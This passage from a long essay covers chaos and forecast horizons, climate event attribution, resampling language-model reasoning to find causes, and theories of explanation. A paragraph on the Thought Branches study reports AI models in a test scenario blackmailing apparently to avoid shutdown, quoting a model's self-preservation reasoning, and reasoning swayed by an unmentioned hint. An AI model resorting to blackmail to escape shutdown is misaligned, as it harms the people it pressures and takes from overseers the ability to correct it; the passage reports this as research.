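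*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the low-compute models are so accurate. The models' training data leave out small and fast motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on larger ones without tracking them. The learned rule is similar to the coarse rules for cellular automata, but approximate, and it also leaves out the motions in which errors grow fastest.

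To test this, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz's simplified model of the atmosphere, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about one-eighth of the true system's. A network trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the true exponent fairly well, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than the first network's.

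They found a similar pattern in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei that comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0 days. This comparison is less clear, because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step can add error.

### Has the horizon moved?

Operational forecasts have gained about a day of lead time, which is valuable but well within what Lorenz's argument allows. It is harder to tell from learned models whether the horizon is longer than he argued, because these models don't reproduce the error growth on which his argument depends.

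Selz and Craig gave six learned models the same tiny starting errors as ICON. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no horizon, since every reduction in the starting error lengthened the forecast by a similar amount. GraphCast had a horizon of about 15 days, but numerical noise from the graphics chips caused it, and the horizon became 17 days on an ordinary processor. In two other models, the rapid error growth disappeared when the researchers changed the processor. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, found that newer models designed to produce ensembles also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

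Vonich and Hakim looked for starting states from which GraphCast would stay close to what the atmosphere had done. Their program compared a forecast with the later record, traced the error back through the network, adjusted the starting state slightly and tried again. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In a smaller set of cases, where the comparison covered 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim think this may mean that small errors affect large-scale weather less than Lorenz believed.

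The method requires knowing the future, so nobody can use it to forecast. How much it reveals about the atmosphere is also unclear. A chaotic model can reach very different futures from nearly identical starts, and someone who already knows the outcome can pick a start that leads there. The adjustments were about the size of ordinary errors in weather analyses, so some of them may have corrected real mistakes. But when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Much of the adjustment therefore probably compensated for faults in GraphCast.

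Beyond two weeks, the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit numbers, and Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit ones. This need for more precision is a familiar sign of chaos. Predicting the logistic map also requires more digits of the starting state for every further step. Selz and Craig consider physics-based models more reliable on this question. For now, the evidence for a horizon of roughly two weeks seems stronger than the evidence against it.

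### Weather and climate

Climate is the statistics of weather over many years, such as the average July temperature or how often a city floods. Scientists can predict some of these statistics decades ahead because chaos prevents them from predicting which state the atmosphere will be in but doesn't change how often each kind of state occurs.

In the logistic map, for example, repeated doubling spreads the angles evenly over the half-turn from almost every starting value. x is below 0.25 when the angle is within 30 degrees of either end, which is a third of the range. So x will be below 0.25 about a third of the time, even though knowing the start to fifteen digits isn't enough to predict whether it will be below 0.25 at step 100. One can also predict the effect of changing the rule. If the 4 becomes 3.9, x can't exceed 0.975 after the first step, wherever it starts.

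In the same way, sunlight, greenhouse gases and the oceans constrain the weather whatever its present state. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January because the city receives more sunlight in July. More carbon dioxide raises average temperatures by reducing the heat that escapes to space. Explaining a particular heatwave is a different problem, because an average doesn't determine a single event.

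Forecasts for the coming weeks and months fall between the two. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) treats the horizon as the information in the starting measurement divided by the rate at which chaos destroys it. For the logistic map, an accuracy of 10⁻¹⁵ is about 50 binary digits, and the map loses one per step, so the horizon is again about 50 steps. Slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ocean lose information more slowly, so their horizon is longer. ECMWF's seasonal forecasts, for example, depend partly on El Niño and La Niña, the slow warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific. The forecasts had only modest skill in 2025, when neither was strong.

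Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The network did about as well as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble overall, and better on several measures in weeks five and six. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a network that makes long-range forecasts in one step instead of hundreds, with skill comparable to ECMWF's system. Training it first required generating more than 10,000 years of simulated weather. A forecaster can therefore answer these less detailed questions without simulating the days in between, but only after a great deal of simulation to train the network.

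Statistics aren't always easier to predict than individual states. In Moore's systems the long-run averages are uncomputable too, so climate prediction depends on the atmosphere's averages being more predictable than those. Past weather may also contain too little information for learned models to predict how the climate responds to new conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that coarse training data could make this worse, noting that simple learned models with some variables missing have failed to reproduce how a system responds to outside changes.

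## How can a single event in a chaotic system be explained?

In event attribution, climate scientists explain a single heatwave or flood by estimating how much some factor, usually human-caused warming, changed its probability or severity. They don't try to determine whether the same heatwave would have happened in a cooler world, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Without a century of emissions, each day's weather would have been different, and nobody can say what a particular July would have been like.

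*Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* compares the problem to smoking and lung cancer, where the influence is also probabilistic. It traces the method to Allen, who proposed in 2003 that scientists ask how climate change has affected the probability of an event.

The calculation compares p₁, the probability of an event at least as severe as the observed one in any one year of the present climate, with p₀, the same probability in a climate without human emissions. The probability ratio is p₁/p₀, and the attributable fraction is 1 − p₀/p₁. If warming turns a 1-in-1,000-year heatwave into a 1-in-100-year heatwave, the ratio is 0.01/0.001 = 10 and the fraction is 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 0.9.

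One would expect ten such heatwaves in a thousand years of the warmer climate, but only one in a thousand years of the cooler climate. Warming therefore accounts for nine of the ten, but nothing about a particular heatwave shows whether it is one of the nine. The fraction describes a class of events, and it is a further claim to say that a particular heatwave had a 90% chance of not happening without warming.

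### The protocol of World Weather Attribution

World Weather Attribution (WWA), an international group of climate scientists that began work in 2015, has done dozens of these studies, some within weeks of the event. *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2020) sets out the group's method in eight steps.

The group first decides whether to study an event based on the severity of its impact, such as the number of deaths. It ignores what it expects to find, because otherwise the collected studies would exaggerate the influence of warming. Some bias remains because events that warming has made rarer prompt fewer studies. The group also checks that there are enough past observations and that climate models can simulate this kind of event.

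The second step is to define the event by a measured quantity, an area, a period and a threshold. For the floods in southern Louisiana in August 2016, scientists used the heaviest three-day rainfall at weather stations on the central Gulf Coast. These choices affect the result. For example, averaging temperature over a larger area smooths out local noise, which makes the warming stand out more and raises the probability ratio.

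Next, the scientists look for a trend in the observations. They fit a probability curve for extremes to the record and let it vary with the global average temperature. For heat the whole curve shifts, and for rain it stretches in proportion. They then calculate the probability of reaching the threshold at today's global temperature and at that of 1900. In the Louisiana study, data from 19 stations with at least 80 years of records gave a probability of about 1 in 500 per year, 2.8 times that in 1900 (uncertainty range 1.7 to 3.8). WWA usually leaves the event itself out of the fit because it was chosen for its severity, and including it would exaggerate the trend.

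This method can produce an infinite ratio. In 2018 the Dutch town of De Bilt broke its record for the highest daily average temperature by 1.6 °C. The curve for 1900 had an upper limit far below the new record, so it gave such a day a probability of zero. Philip and colleagues prefer to say that such a day was extremely unlikely around 1900, because the infinite ratio depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

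Records alone can't establish the cause of a trend, so the fourth and fifth steps use climate models. The scientists keep only models whose extremes resemble the observed ones, and they require at least two. For heatwaves in India, they rejected a whole set of models because it simulated a strong rise in the hottest afternoon temperature of the year, which the records don't show. Growing air pollution and irrigation have offset the warming there, but the models left out irrigation and probably understated the effect of pollution.

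The scientists then run the remaining models many times under present conditions and many times without human emissions. After floods in northern England and Scotland in December 2015, they found that rainfall with a 1-in-5 chance each year in the present climate would have had about a 1-in-10 chance without the emissions.

In the sixth step, the group combines the results from records and models into one ratio, with a wider uncertainty range where they disagree. If the observed and modelled trends are incompatible, it gives no ratio. In the seventh step, the group examines who was exposed to the event and how vulnerable they were. In a study of a drought in São Paulo, for instance, scientists found no trend in rainfall. The city ran short of water because more people were using its water system and each was using more.

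Finally, the group concludes that climate change made the event more likely, that it made the event less likely, that it did not alter the event's frequency, or that scientists cannot tell. For a drought in Ethiopia in 2015, the ratio could have been anything from 0.3 to 5. Philip and colleagues give this as an example of no change, but that conclusion seems too strong, because the range also allows a fivefold increase.

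### The Russian heatwave of 2010

In July 2010 an area of high pressure stalled over western Russia, and the region had its warmest July since at least 1880, with an average temperature more than 5 °C above normal. Oxford University's *Russian heat wave 'had both manmade and natural causes'* gives estimates of 55,000 deaths, a 25% drop in the year's crop production and more than $15 billion in economic losses.

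Dole, Hoerling and colleagues concluded in *Was there a basis for anticipating the 2010 Russian heat wave?* (2011) that the heatwave was mainly natural. They found no warming trend in the region's July temperatures between 1880 and 2009, and many earlier hot Julys there had come with a similar stalled area of high pressure, called a block. They also ran two atmospheric models 50 times each with the sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide levels of July 2010. The average response was weak, but individual runs produced a block and a heatwave much like the real ones. Natural variability could therefore produce such an event on its own. Forecasts that started in early June gave no sign of the heatwave, and only those from late June, when the block was already present, pointed towards a longer block and higher temperatures.

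Rahmstorf and Coumou (2011), in *Increase of Extreme Events in a Warming World*, appeared to reach the opposite conclusion, estimating an 80% probability that Moscow's July record would not have occurred without warming. They split the city's July temperatures into a smooth trend and random variation from year to year, then generated 100,000 artificial histories by adding new random variation to the trend. They found that warming had multiplied the expected number of heat records in the latest decade by five. One record in five would therefore have occurred without warming, so the probability that warming was necessary for a given record is 1 − 1/5, or 80%.

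Part of the dispute was about the data. In *The Moscow Warming Hole* (2011), Rahmstorf and Coumou point out that Dole and colleagues used records corrected for the extra heat that cities produce. Moscow's extra heat occurs mostly in winter, but the correction lowered the trend by 1.8 °C in every month, which turned a strong July warming into a slight cooling. Satellite measurements over a large region around the city showed July warming of 1.4 °C between 1979 and 2009.

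Otto, Massey and colleagues (2012), in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, argued that the two groups had answered different questions. They ran an atmospheric model 1,600 times for the 1960s and 1,200 times for the 2000s. July heat as severe as that of 2010 occurred once in 99 years in the 1960s runs and once in 33 years in the 2000s runs. The probability had tripled, so the attributable fraction was two-thirds. But a once-in-33-years heatwave had become only about 1 °C hotter. Most of the 5 °C anomaly was therefore natural, as Dole and colleagues had found, while most of the risk came from the warming trend, as Rahmstorf and Coumou had found.

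A bell curve shows how a small shift can have such a large effect on probability. Suppose July temperatures vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2.25 °C. A July at least 5.2 °C above average, or 2.3 standard deviations, happens about once in a hundred years. If the average rises by 1 °C, the same temperature is only 1.9 standard deviations above it, and a July at least that hot happens about once in 32 years. The effect is larger for more extreme temperatures. The same 1 °C rise makes a July at least 2 °C above the old average less than twice as likely, but one at least 8 °C above it about five times as likely. A probability ratio is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how extreme the event was.

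The reconciliation is incomplete because it depends on a warming trend. If Dole and colleagues had been right that July temperatures had not risen at all, the probability of such a heatwave would probably not have risen much either. Otto and colleagues found a significant trend using only observations since 1950, which they considered more reliable. They estimated that this trend made a heatwave like the one in 2010 three to four times as likely, which roughly agrees with the model runs.

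They call their model results illustrative. The model was 3 °C too hot, and the figures depend on how they corrected it. They also compared the 2000s with the 1960s rather than with a world without emissions. Still, the study shows why the number of runs matters. In 50 runs, a 1-in-33-year event would occur about 1.5 times on average and a 1-in-99-year event about 0.5 times, far too few to tell them apart. Dole and colleagues acknowledged that 50 runs could not show how the probability of extremes had changed.

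### Holding the weather fixed

A probability ratio leaves out how a particular event came about. In *Attribution of climate extreme events* (2015), Kevin Trenberth, John Fasullo and Theodore Shepherd proposed taking the large-scale wind pattern as given and asking to what extent warmer seas and moister air worsened its effects. For the Russian heatwave, that would mean imposing the 2010 block on a model and comparing the temperatures beneath it with and without human warming. Climate scientists call this the storyline approach. Its main justification is that models simulate how warming affects heat and moisture much more reliably than how it affects the winds.

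The main objection is that the winds may change too. If severe heat occurs only during a block, the probability ratio is the change in how often blocks occur multiplied by the change in how likely each block is to bring severe heat. If blocks become half as common but each is three times as likely to bring severe heat, the overall ratio is 1.5. A storyline study would report only the threefold increase. Dole and colleagues cite simulations in which blocks over Europe and the Atlantic do become less frequent later this century.

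Philip and colleagues also object that, because the winds on the day were close to ideal for producing the extreme, almost any change to the simulation, even a cooler climate, may make the event less likely. They recommend simulating a warmer climate as well. If the event is worse in the present climate than in either the cooler or the warmer one, this selection effect has probably distorted the result.

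Defenders of storylines reply that the two approaches answer different questions. Elisabeth Lloyd and Naomi Oreskes argued in 2018 that neither is right or wrong in general and that the choice should depend on what people want to know. Philip and colleagues largely agree. They consider storylines useful for understanding the origin of one event but prefer probabilities for routine work because planners need to know how often to expect such events.

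A study can also use both. *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave* describes simulations that started from ocean and air conditions like those before the record warmth of 2023. Some produced far more intense and longer-lasting heatwaves than the real one. To find out how often such extremes might occur as the world warms, the researchers had to switch to ordinary simulations that did not start from those conditions.

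Forecast-based attribution falls between the two approaches. Nicholas Leach and colleagues, in *Heatwave attribution based on reliable operational weather forecasts* (2024), studied the heatwave of June 2021 in the Pacific Northwest of North America, which was so extreme that it was hard to analyze with conventional methods. ECMWF's forecasting system had predicted it, so they reran those forecasts with less carbon dioxide and a cooler ocean. They concluded that human influence had made the event at least 8 times as likely, with a range of 2 to 50.

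This method gives good reason to trust the model, because the model had successfully predicted the event. A forecast started a few days before the event keeps the winds nearly fixed, as a storyline does. One started earlier, up to the forecast horizon, lets them vary more. But the method only works for events that forecasters predicted. A short rerun also gives the air and soil little time to adjust to the cooler ocean, so it may understate the effect of warming.

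### Attributing heat to individual companies

Researchers have recently extended event attribution to many events at once and to particular emitters. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (2025), Yann Quilcaille and colleagues analysed 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023. They found that warming made the median heatwave about 20 times as likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times as likely in 2010–2019. A quarter of the 213 would have been virtually impossible without warming. They also estimated the contributions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers, which together account for about half of the increase in heatwave intensity. Each producer's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would otherwise have been virtually impossible.

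Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (2025), traced the effects of emissions as far as economic damage. They simulated the climate with all emissions and again without those of one company, then used past data to estimate how the difference in extreme heat affected economic growth. By their estimate, emissions linked to Chevron caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses from 1991 to 2020.

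Such contributions don't simply add up. Suppose that, in the bell-curve example, two companies each caused half of the 1 °C of warming. Together they raised the yearly probability of the heatwave by 2.1 percentage points, from about 1.0% to 3.1%. Adding one company's warming to the original climate raises the probability by 0.8 points, while removing it from the present climate lowers the probability by 1.3. The two companies' shares therefore add up to 1.6 or 2.5 points, depending on the method, rather than 2.1. A court that wanted to divide responsibility would have to choose a rule that the climate model doesn't provide.

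Even a very large ratio can leave much of an event unexplained. *Record sea surface temperature jump in 2023–2024 unlikely but not unexpected* reports that the sudden rise in global sea surface temperature would not have been possible without human warming. Yet even at the current rate of warming, it was a 1-in-512-year event (uncertainty range 205 to 1,185 years). Warming therefore doesn't explain why the jump came in 2023 rather than another year.

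### Rerunning a language model

Event attribution requires a trusted model of the system, many reruns, a defined counterfactual and a defined class of events. Language models have a major advantage over the atmosphere here because anyone who has the network can rerun the system itself rather than an approximate model of it. Repeated runs from the same text also show how likely each outcome was.

The closest existing practice is to restart a model's written reasoning from a chosen point. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors*, using a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences. At each sentence, they cut the text and let the model continue 100 times. They then compared the final answers it reached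 when the original sentence was kept with those it reached when it wrote a sentence with a different meaning.

The influence of a sentence was the sum, over all possible answers, of p log(p/q), where p is the probability of an answer with the replacement sentence and q is its probability with the original. The sum is zero if replacing the sentence made no difference. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that carried out calculations, probably because earlier sentences had already determined which calculations would follow.

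In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the right answer is 19. At first the model's reasoning pointed to 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it started to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Older studies often measured a sentence's importance by stopping the model and making it answer immediately. That method would have missed the importance of sentence 13, because the model had not yet done the calculation that the sentence started.

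A single word can also change the outcome of a language model's answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on seven tasks by restarting its answers at every token and trying each likely alternative. In one answer, the correct name remained the most likely outcome until the 34th token, after which the model almost always gave a wrong name. Some such shifts came at punctuation marks or spaces, and the paper describes the model's behaviour as more chaotic than its confident final answers suggest.

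In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) qualified that impression by restarting the answers of two 8-billion-parameter models to 100 multiple-choice questions, 200 times at each point. With this many reruns, most of the apparent jumps disappeared, and the probabilities changed smoothly except at a few sharp forks. Much of the earlier noise had come from using too few reruns. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of reruns, so halving it takes four times as many. The experiment used 1.77 billion tokens. A statistical method that pools neighbouring points cut the computation to about an eighth with little loss of accuracy overall, but it did not help at the largest forks, which are often what an investigator most wants to find.

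The choice of counterfactual matters as much here as in climate science. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a test scenario in which AI models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to avoid being shut down. For each of four models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. The model often brought up a removed idea again later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer returned. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the decision. If two outcomes were equally likely, the measured effect would shift their probabilities by two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

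This is good evidence that those sentences did not drive the decision, but something like self-preservation could still have done so, since a cause need not appear in the text. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They took reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it and copied increasingly long portions into a prompt that had no hint. The wrong answer usually became gradually more likely, with no jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced the reasoning through many small changes, much as a warming trend makes heatwaves more likely without producing any particular atmospheric block.

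In the same experiments, inserting a handwritten sentence into a model's reasoning usually had little effect, but a sentence with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself in that context could change the outcome greatly. The model's later reasoning often made no use of the handwritten sentence or soon contradicted it. An investigator who tested only handwritten changes might therefore wrongly conclude that an idea had no influence.

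### When nobody can rerun the system

These experiments used short, self-contained tasks. When an AI agent causes harm in a live system, an investigator may still be able to rerun the network if the company has kept the model, the full text of its inputs and its settings. But once the agent sends an email or changes a file, what happens next depends on people and other programs, which nobody can return to their earlier state. For the same reason, nobody could rerun the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

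The investigator would then need a simulation of the surroundings and a reason to trust it. WWA tests climate models against past observations, ideally a consistent record of 150 years. Companies often replace AI models within months, so there may be only a handful of comparable incidents with the same model to test the simulation against.

Rare failures also take many reruns to study. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, the failure probably won't appear in a hundred reruns, and an investigator needs about 100,000 to see it ten times. To learn whether some factor doubled the rate, the investigator has to do that many reruns both with and without the factor.

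The counterfactual is easy to define if the suspected cause is a sentence in the prompt, because one can delete the sentence. If the suspected cause is something in the training data, the equivalent test is to train another network without that data, which may be far too expensive for a large model. The class of events is often unclear as well. "The agent sent this exact message" is so narrow that it may never happen again, while "the agent did something harmful" groups together failures that have unrelated causes.

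An investigator can still do something like a storyline study by keeping the recorded surroundings fixed and resampling only the agent's next action. Philip and colleagues' warning about selection applies here too. The record comes from an occasion when all the conditions for the failure were present, so almost any change to it may seem to prevent the failure. To check for this, the investigator can also make irrelevant changes and see whether they reduce the failure rate by as much. If the records are incomplete or the simulation can't reproduce known incidents, the right conclusion is the last of WWA's four, that nobody can tell whether the suspected factor made a difference.

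## Must an explanation be shorter than what it explains?

Some philosophers and scientists think an explanation must be shorter than what it explains, while others think its length doesn't matter. They don't always mean the same thing by "short". It can mean that an explanation contains few symbols, takes little computation to apply, or is quick for a person to read and follow. For example, an attribution study may need to simulate thousands of summers to calculate a single ratio, which takes a second to read.

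### Explanation as compression

Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of description length, holds that comprehension is compression. In *The Limits of Reason* (2006), he treats a scientific theory as a program whose output is the observations. A program as long as the observations explains nothing, because any data can be produced by a program of that length that simply contains them. Chaitin credits the idea to Leibniz, who noted in 1686 that any random scatter of points lies on a curve given by some formula. A formula therefore shows that the points follow a law only if it is simpler than the points.

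The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar test in *Real Patterns* (1991). In his view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing them bit by bit, whether or not anyone has found that description. He illustrated this with pictures of five black bars. Each picture had 900 dots and a different amount of noise. If 1% of the dots have the wrong colour, one can describe the picture as "five bars" plus a list of nine exceptions, which takes about 70 binary digits instead of 900. With 10% wrong, the exceptions take about 420 digits, and with 25% about 725. At 50%, the description saves no digits and the bars are no longer visible.

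Dennett also valued patterns because they save computation. In the Game of Life, a glider is a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that it will be 250 squares away after a thousand steps if nothing gets in its way.

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Michael Friedman argued that science explains by reducing the total number of facts that people have to accept without a reason. For example, the theory that gases consist of moving molecules accounts for Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and also for how fast gases diffuse and how much heat they absorb. Philip Kitcher found a flaw in Friedman's way of counting independent facts. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), he counted patterns of argument instead, so on his account a good theory derives many conclusions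 by using a few patterns repeatedly.

An individual explanation doesn't have to be short. Boyle's law takes one line to state, but deriving it from the motion of molecules takes much longer. Unification, which means explaining many phenomena with the same few patterns, doesn't guarantee less computation. The equations of fluid motion apply to both the weather and ocean currents, but forecasting from them takes a supercomputer. Unification mainly reduces how much there is to learn, because a student who has mastered a few patterns can follow many derivations.

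Rule 30 is a difficult case for the compression view. A few lines of code generate its middle column, so by Chaitin's standard people comprehend it very well, yet they don't know whether its two colours appear equally often in the long run. Chaitin could reply that the code explains the cells and that the balance of colours is a separate fact needing its own explanation. That seems right, but it means a very short description of some data can leave the most striking thing about them unexplained. The short code also doesn't reduce the computation needed to work out the cells.

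### Explanation as finding causes

Compression can also succeed without explaining anything. "Storms follow a falling barometer" summarises many weather records, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm, because pushing its needle down by hand wouldn't cause one. James Woodward based his account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) on this kind of test. He holds that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second, provided the intervention doesn't affect the second by any other route. On this account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different, and the explanation doesn't have to be short.

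By Woodward's standard, the long list of cell updates behind a distant cell of Rule 30 explains that cell's colour, because anyone can change an earlier cell and work out what would have followed. But working it out may require repeating nearly the whole run. Woodward's theory is about which information explains an outcome, so it allows an explanation that no person could use.

In *Depth* (2008), Michael Strevens gives a method for deciding what an explanation can leave out. One starts with a causal model detailed enough to imply the event, then removes a detail or makes it vaguer. If the model still implies the event, the detail made no difference and doesn't belong in the explanation. When a heavy ball breaks a window, the explanation can omit the ball's colour and exact weight. The result is usually much shorter than the full causal history, but how much shorter depends on the system.

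Rule 90 shows how widely this can vary. Suppose the first row has random colours. By Lucas's result, the colour of a cell in row 1,024 depends on only two cells of the first row, so an explanation can ignore all the others. The colour of a cell in row 1,023 depends on 1,024 of them, and flipping any one would flip the result, so an explanation can't ignore any of them. We can still give a short, readable explanation that the cell is black because an odd number of those 1,024 cells were black, but checking it means looking at all of them.

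### Simulation as explanation

Other writers accept a simulation as an explanation. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) calls a large-scale feature weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live cells in the Game of Life, takes 1,103 steps to settle down. The rules determine that number, but people know it because they ran the pattern. Bedau considers following the causes step by step a real explanation, and sometimes the only one available. He later called such explanations "incompressible", meaning that they have no shortcut, even though the rules and the five starting cells can be described very briefly.

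Joshua Epstein made simulation a requirement for explaining social patterns. His motto, from a 1999 paper on what he called generative social science, was "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." The standard example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Strongly segregated districts can form even if every household would be content with two-thirds of its neighbours being unlike it. Epstein cautioned that growing a pattern is not enough to explain it, because several sets of rules may produce the same pattern.

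Critics of simulation also object that a rerun reproduces the behaviour without giving a reason for it, as with Langton's ant. This is a good objection to a single run, but it is weaker when researchers vary the model. Axtell, Epstein and colleagues in effect did this when they simulated Long House Valley in Arizona, which its farmers abandoned around 1300. Their program gave households the harvests that the reconstructed climate would have allowed. The simulated population fell steeply, as the real one had, but didn't disappear, because the valley could still have fed a smaller community. The environment therefore explained much of the decline but not why everyone left.

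That conclusion answers one of Woodward's questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Reaching such conclusions usually takes many runs, so the explanation may be easy to read and still require far more computation than the process it explains.

### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the compression view. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. Rao measures simplicity by description length, so g counts as understandable if some program of at most k bits computes it. Rao's complexity gap theorem is that an explanation significantly simpler than the system must differ from it on some inputs.

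This follows almost immediately from the definitions. If g gave the same output as f for every input, any program that computed one would compute the other. Their shortest programs would then have the same length, so g would not be simpler.

The theorem doesn't limit how rare the differences may be. Suppose a model takes strings of 300 binary digits and outputs yes or no. The model follows a simple rule except on a million inputs chosen at random, where it gives the opposite answer. Listing the exceptions takes about 280 million binary digits, so the rule is far simpler than the model, and the theorem applies. But the rule gives the wrong output for fewer than one input in 10⁸⁴. If an explanation only has to match the model on inputs that come up in practice, a much simpler function may do so perfectly.

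Rao's error bounds are more informative because they relate the size of the error to the length of the explanation. One set covers Lipschitz functions, whose output changes at a limited rate as the inputs change. The necessary length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. For example, if every input runs from 0 to 1, a lookup table with ten values per input needs 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Halving the spacing between values, which roughly halves the error, multiplies the number of entries by 4 for two inputs and by 1,024 for ten.

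These figures describe the hardest functions of this kind. The average of ten inputs also changes slowly, but one line describes it exactly. To apply the bound to a particular neural network, one would have to show that it is a hard case, and no general method can compute description length. Rao also proves that a much simpler explanation of a random function must have substantial error, but a network trained on regular data need not resemble a random function.

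Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. This is correct if "unrestricted" includes functions that no simple function approximates, but it doesn't establish that the systems people build compute such functions. Rao also finds that explanations can be much simpler when they only have to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to know why a bank's software refused a loan.

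Rao's definition of an explanation matters more here than the theorem. Rao requires an explanation to be a substitute for the model that takes the same inputs and returns nearly the same outputs. Condrey's proof that no column of Rule 30 settles on one colour would not qualify, because it doesn't give the colour of any particular cell. A causal account like Woodward's might not qualify either. Rao also uses description length to measure the mental effort of understanding a function, and by that measure Rule 30 is easy to understand.

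### A measured trade-off

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much accuracy a shorter explanation loses. They trained 151 very small networks to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to test exhaustively. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of them correctly.

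The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, with one layer and one attention head. An attention head controls how much each item in the input contributes to the output. By studying the weights, Gross and colleagues found that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention. A number ten higher than another gets more than 200,000 times as much attention, so the output is nearly always the largest number. Removing the part of the attention that depends on the order of the inputs hardly changed the accuracy.

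This is a mechanistic explanation, an account of behaviour in terms of a system's internal parts and what they compute. Gross and colleagues used it to prove that each network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Each proof combines a general mathematical argument with a calculation on the weights of the network in question. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and tried 102 strategies. The main results, averaged over the 151 networks, were:

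| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and uses no knowledge of how it works. The cubic proof treats the parts of the network separately, so it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ combinations, about 260,000. Since the order of the inputs has little effect, the proof can assume the worst possible order without losing much. The sub-cubic proof relies on more of the explanation to avoid checking these combinations one by one.

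The last column measures how much of the network each proof treats as unknown. For brute force, this is 64 output values for each of the 17 million inputs, or about 2³⁰ numbers in all.

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by a further 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy is the same throughout.

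Short proofs guarantee less because the explanation is not exact. A real network differs from its description by many small amounts that look like noise. In practice these largely cancel, but a proof that doesn't account for each of them has to allow for the worst case, where they all add up against the right answer. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms of size 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative. Their sum is typically about 0.1, but it could be as large as 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't rule one out.

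The problem gets worse when noise passes from one component to the next, because the worst cases compound. With one cruder way of bounding the leftover terms, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003% (some 57 of the 17 million inputs), while a program that always answered "63" would be right for 6% of them. Tracking the noise in more detail gives a better guarantee but makes the proof longer again.

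These proofs became shorter only in the sense that they needed less computation. One sentence can explain the brute-force proof, but the others need pages of mathematics to justify skipping cases. The networks were also tiny, and brute force was practical only for inputs of up to four numbers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of explaining networks, allows an explanation to be as large as the network.

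### A proof without a readable reason

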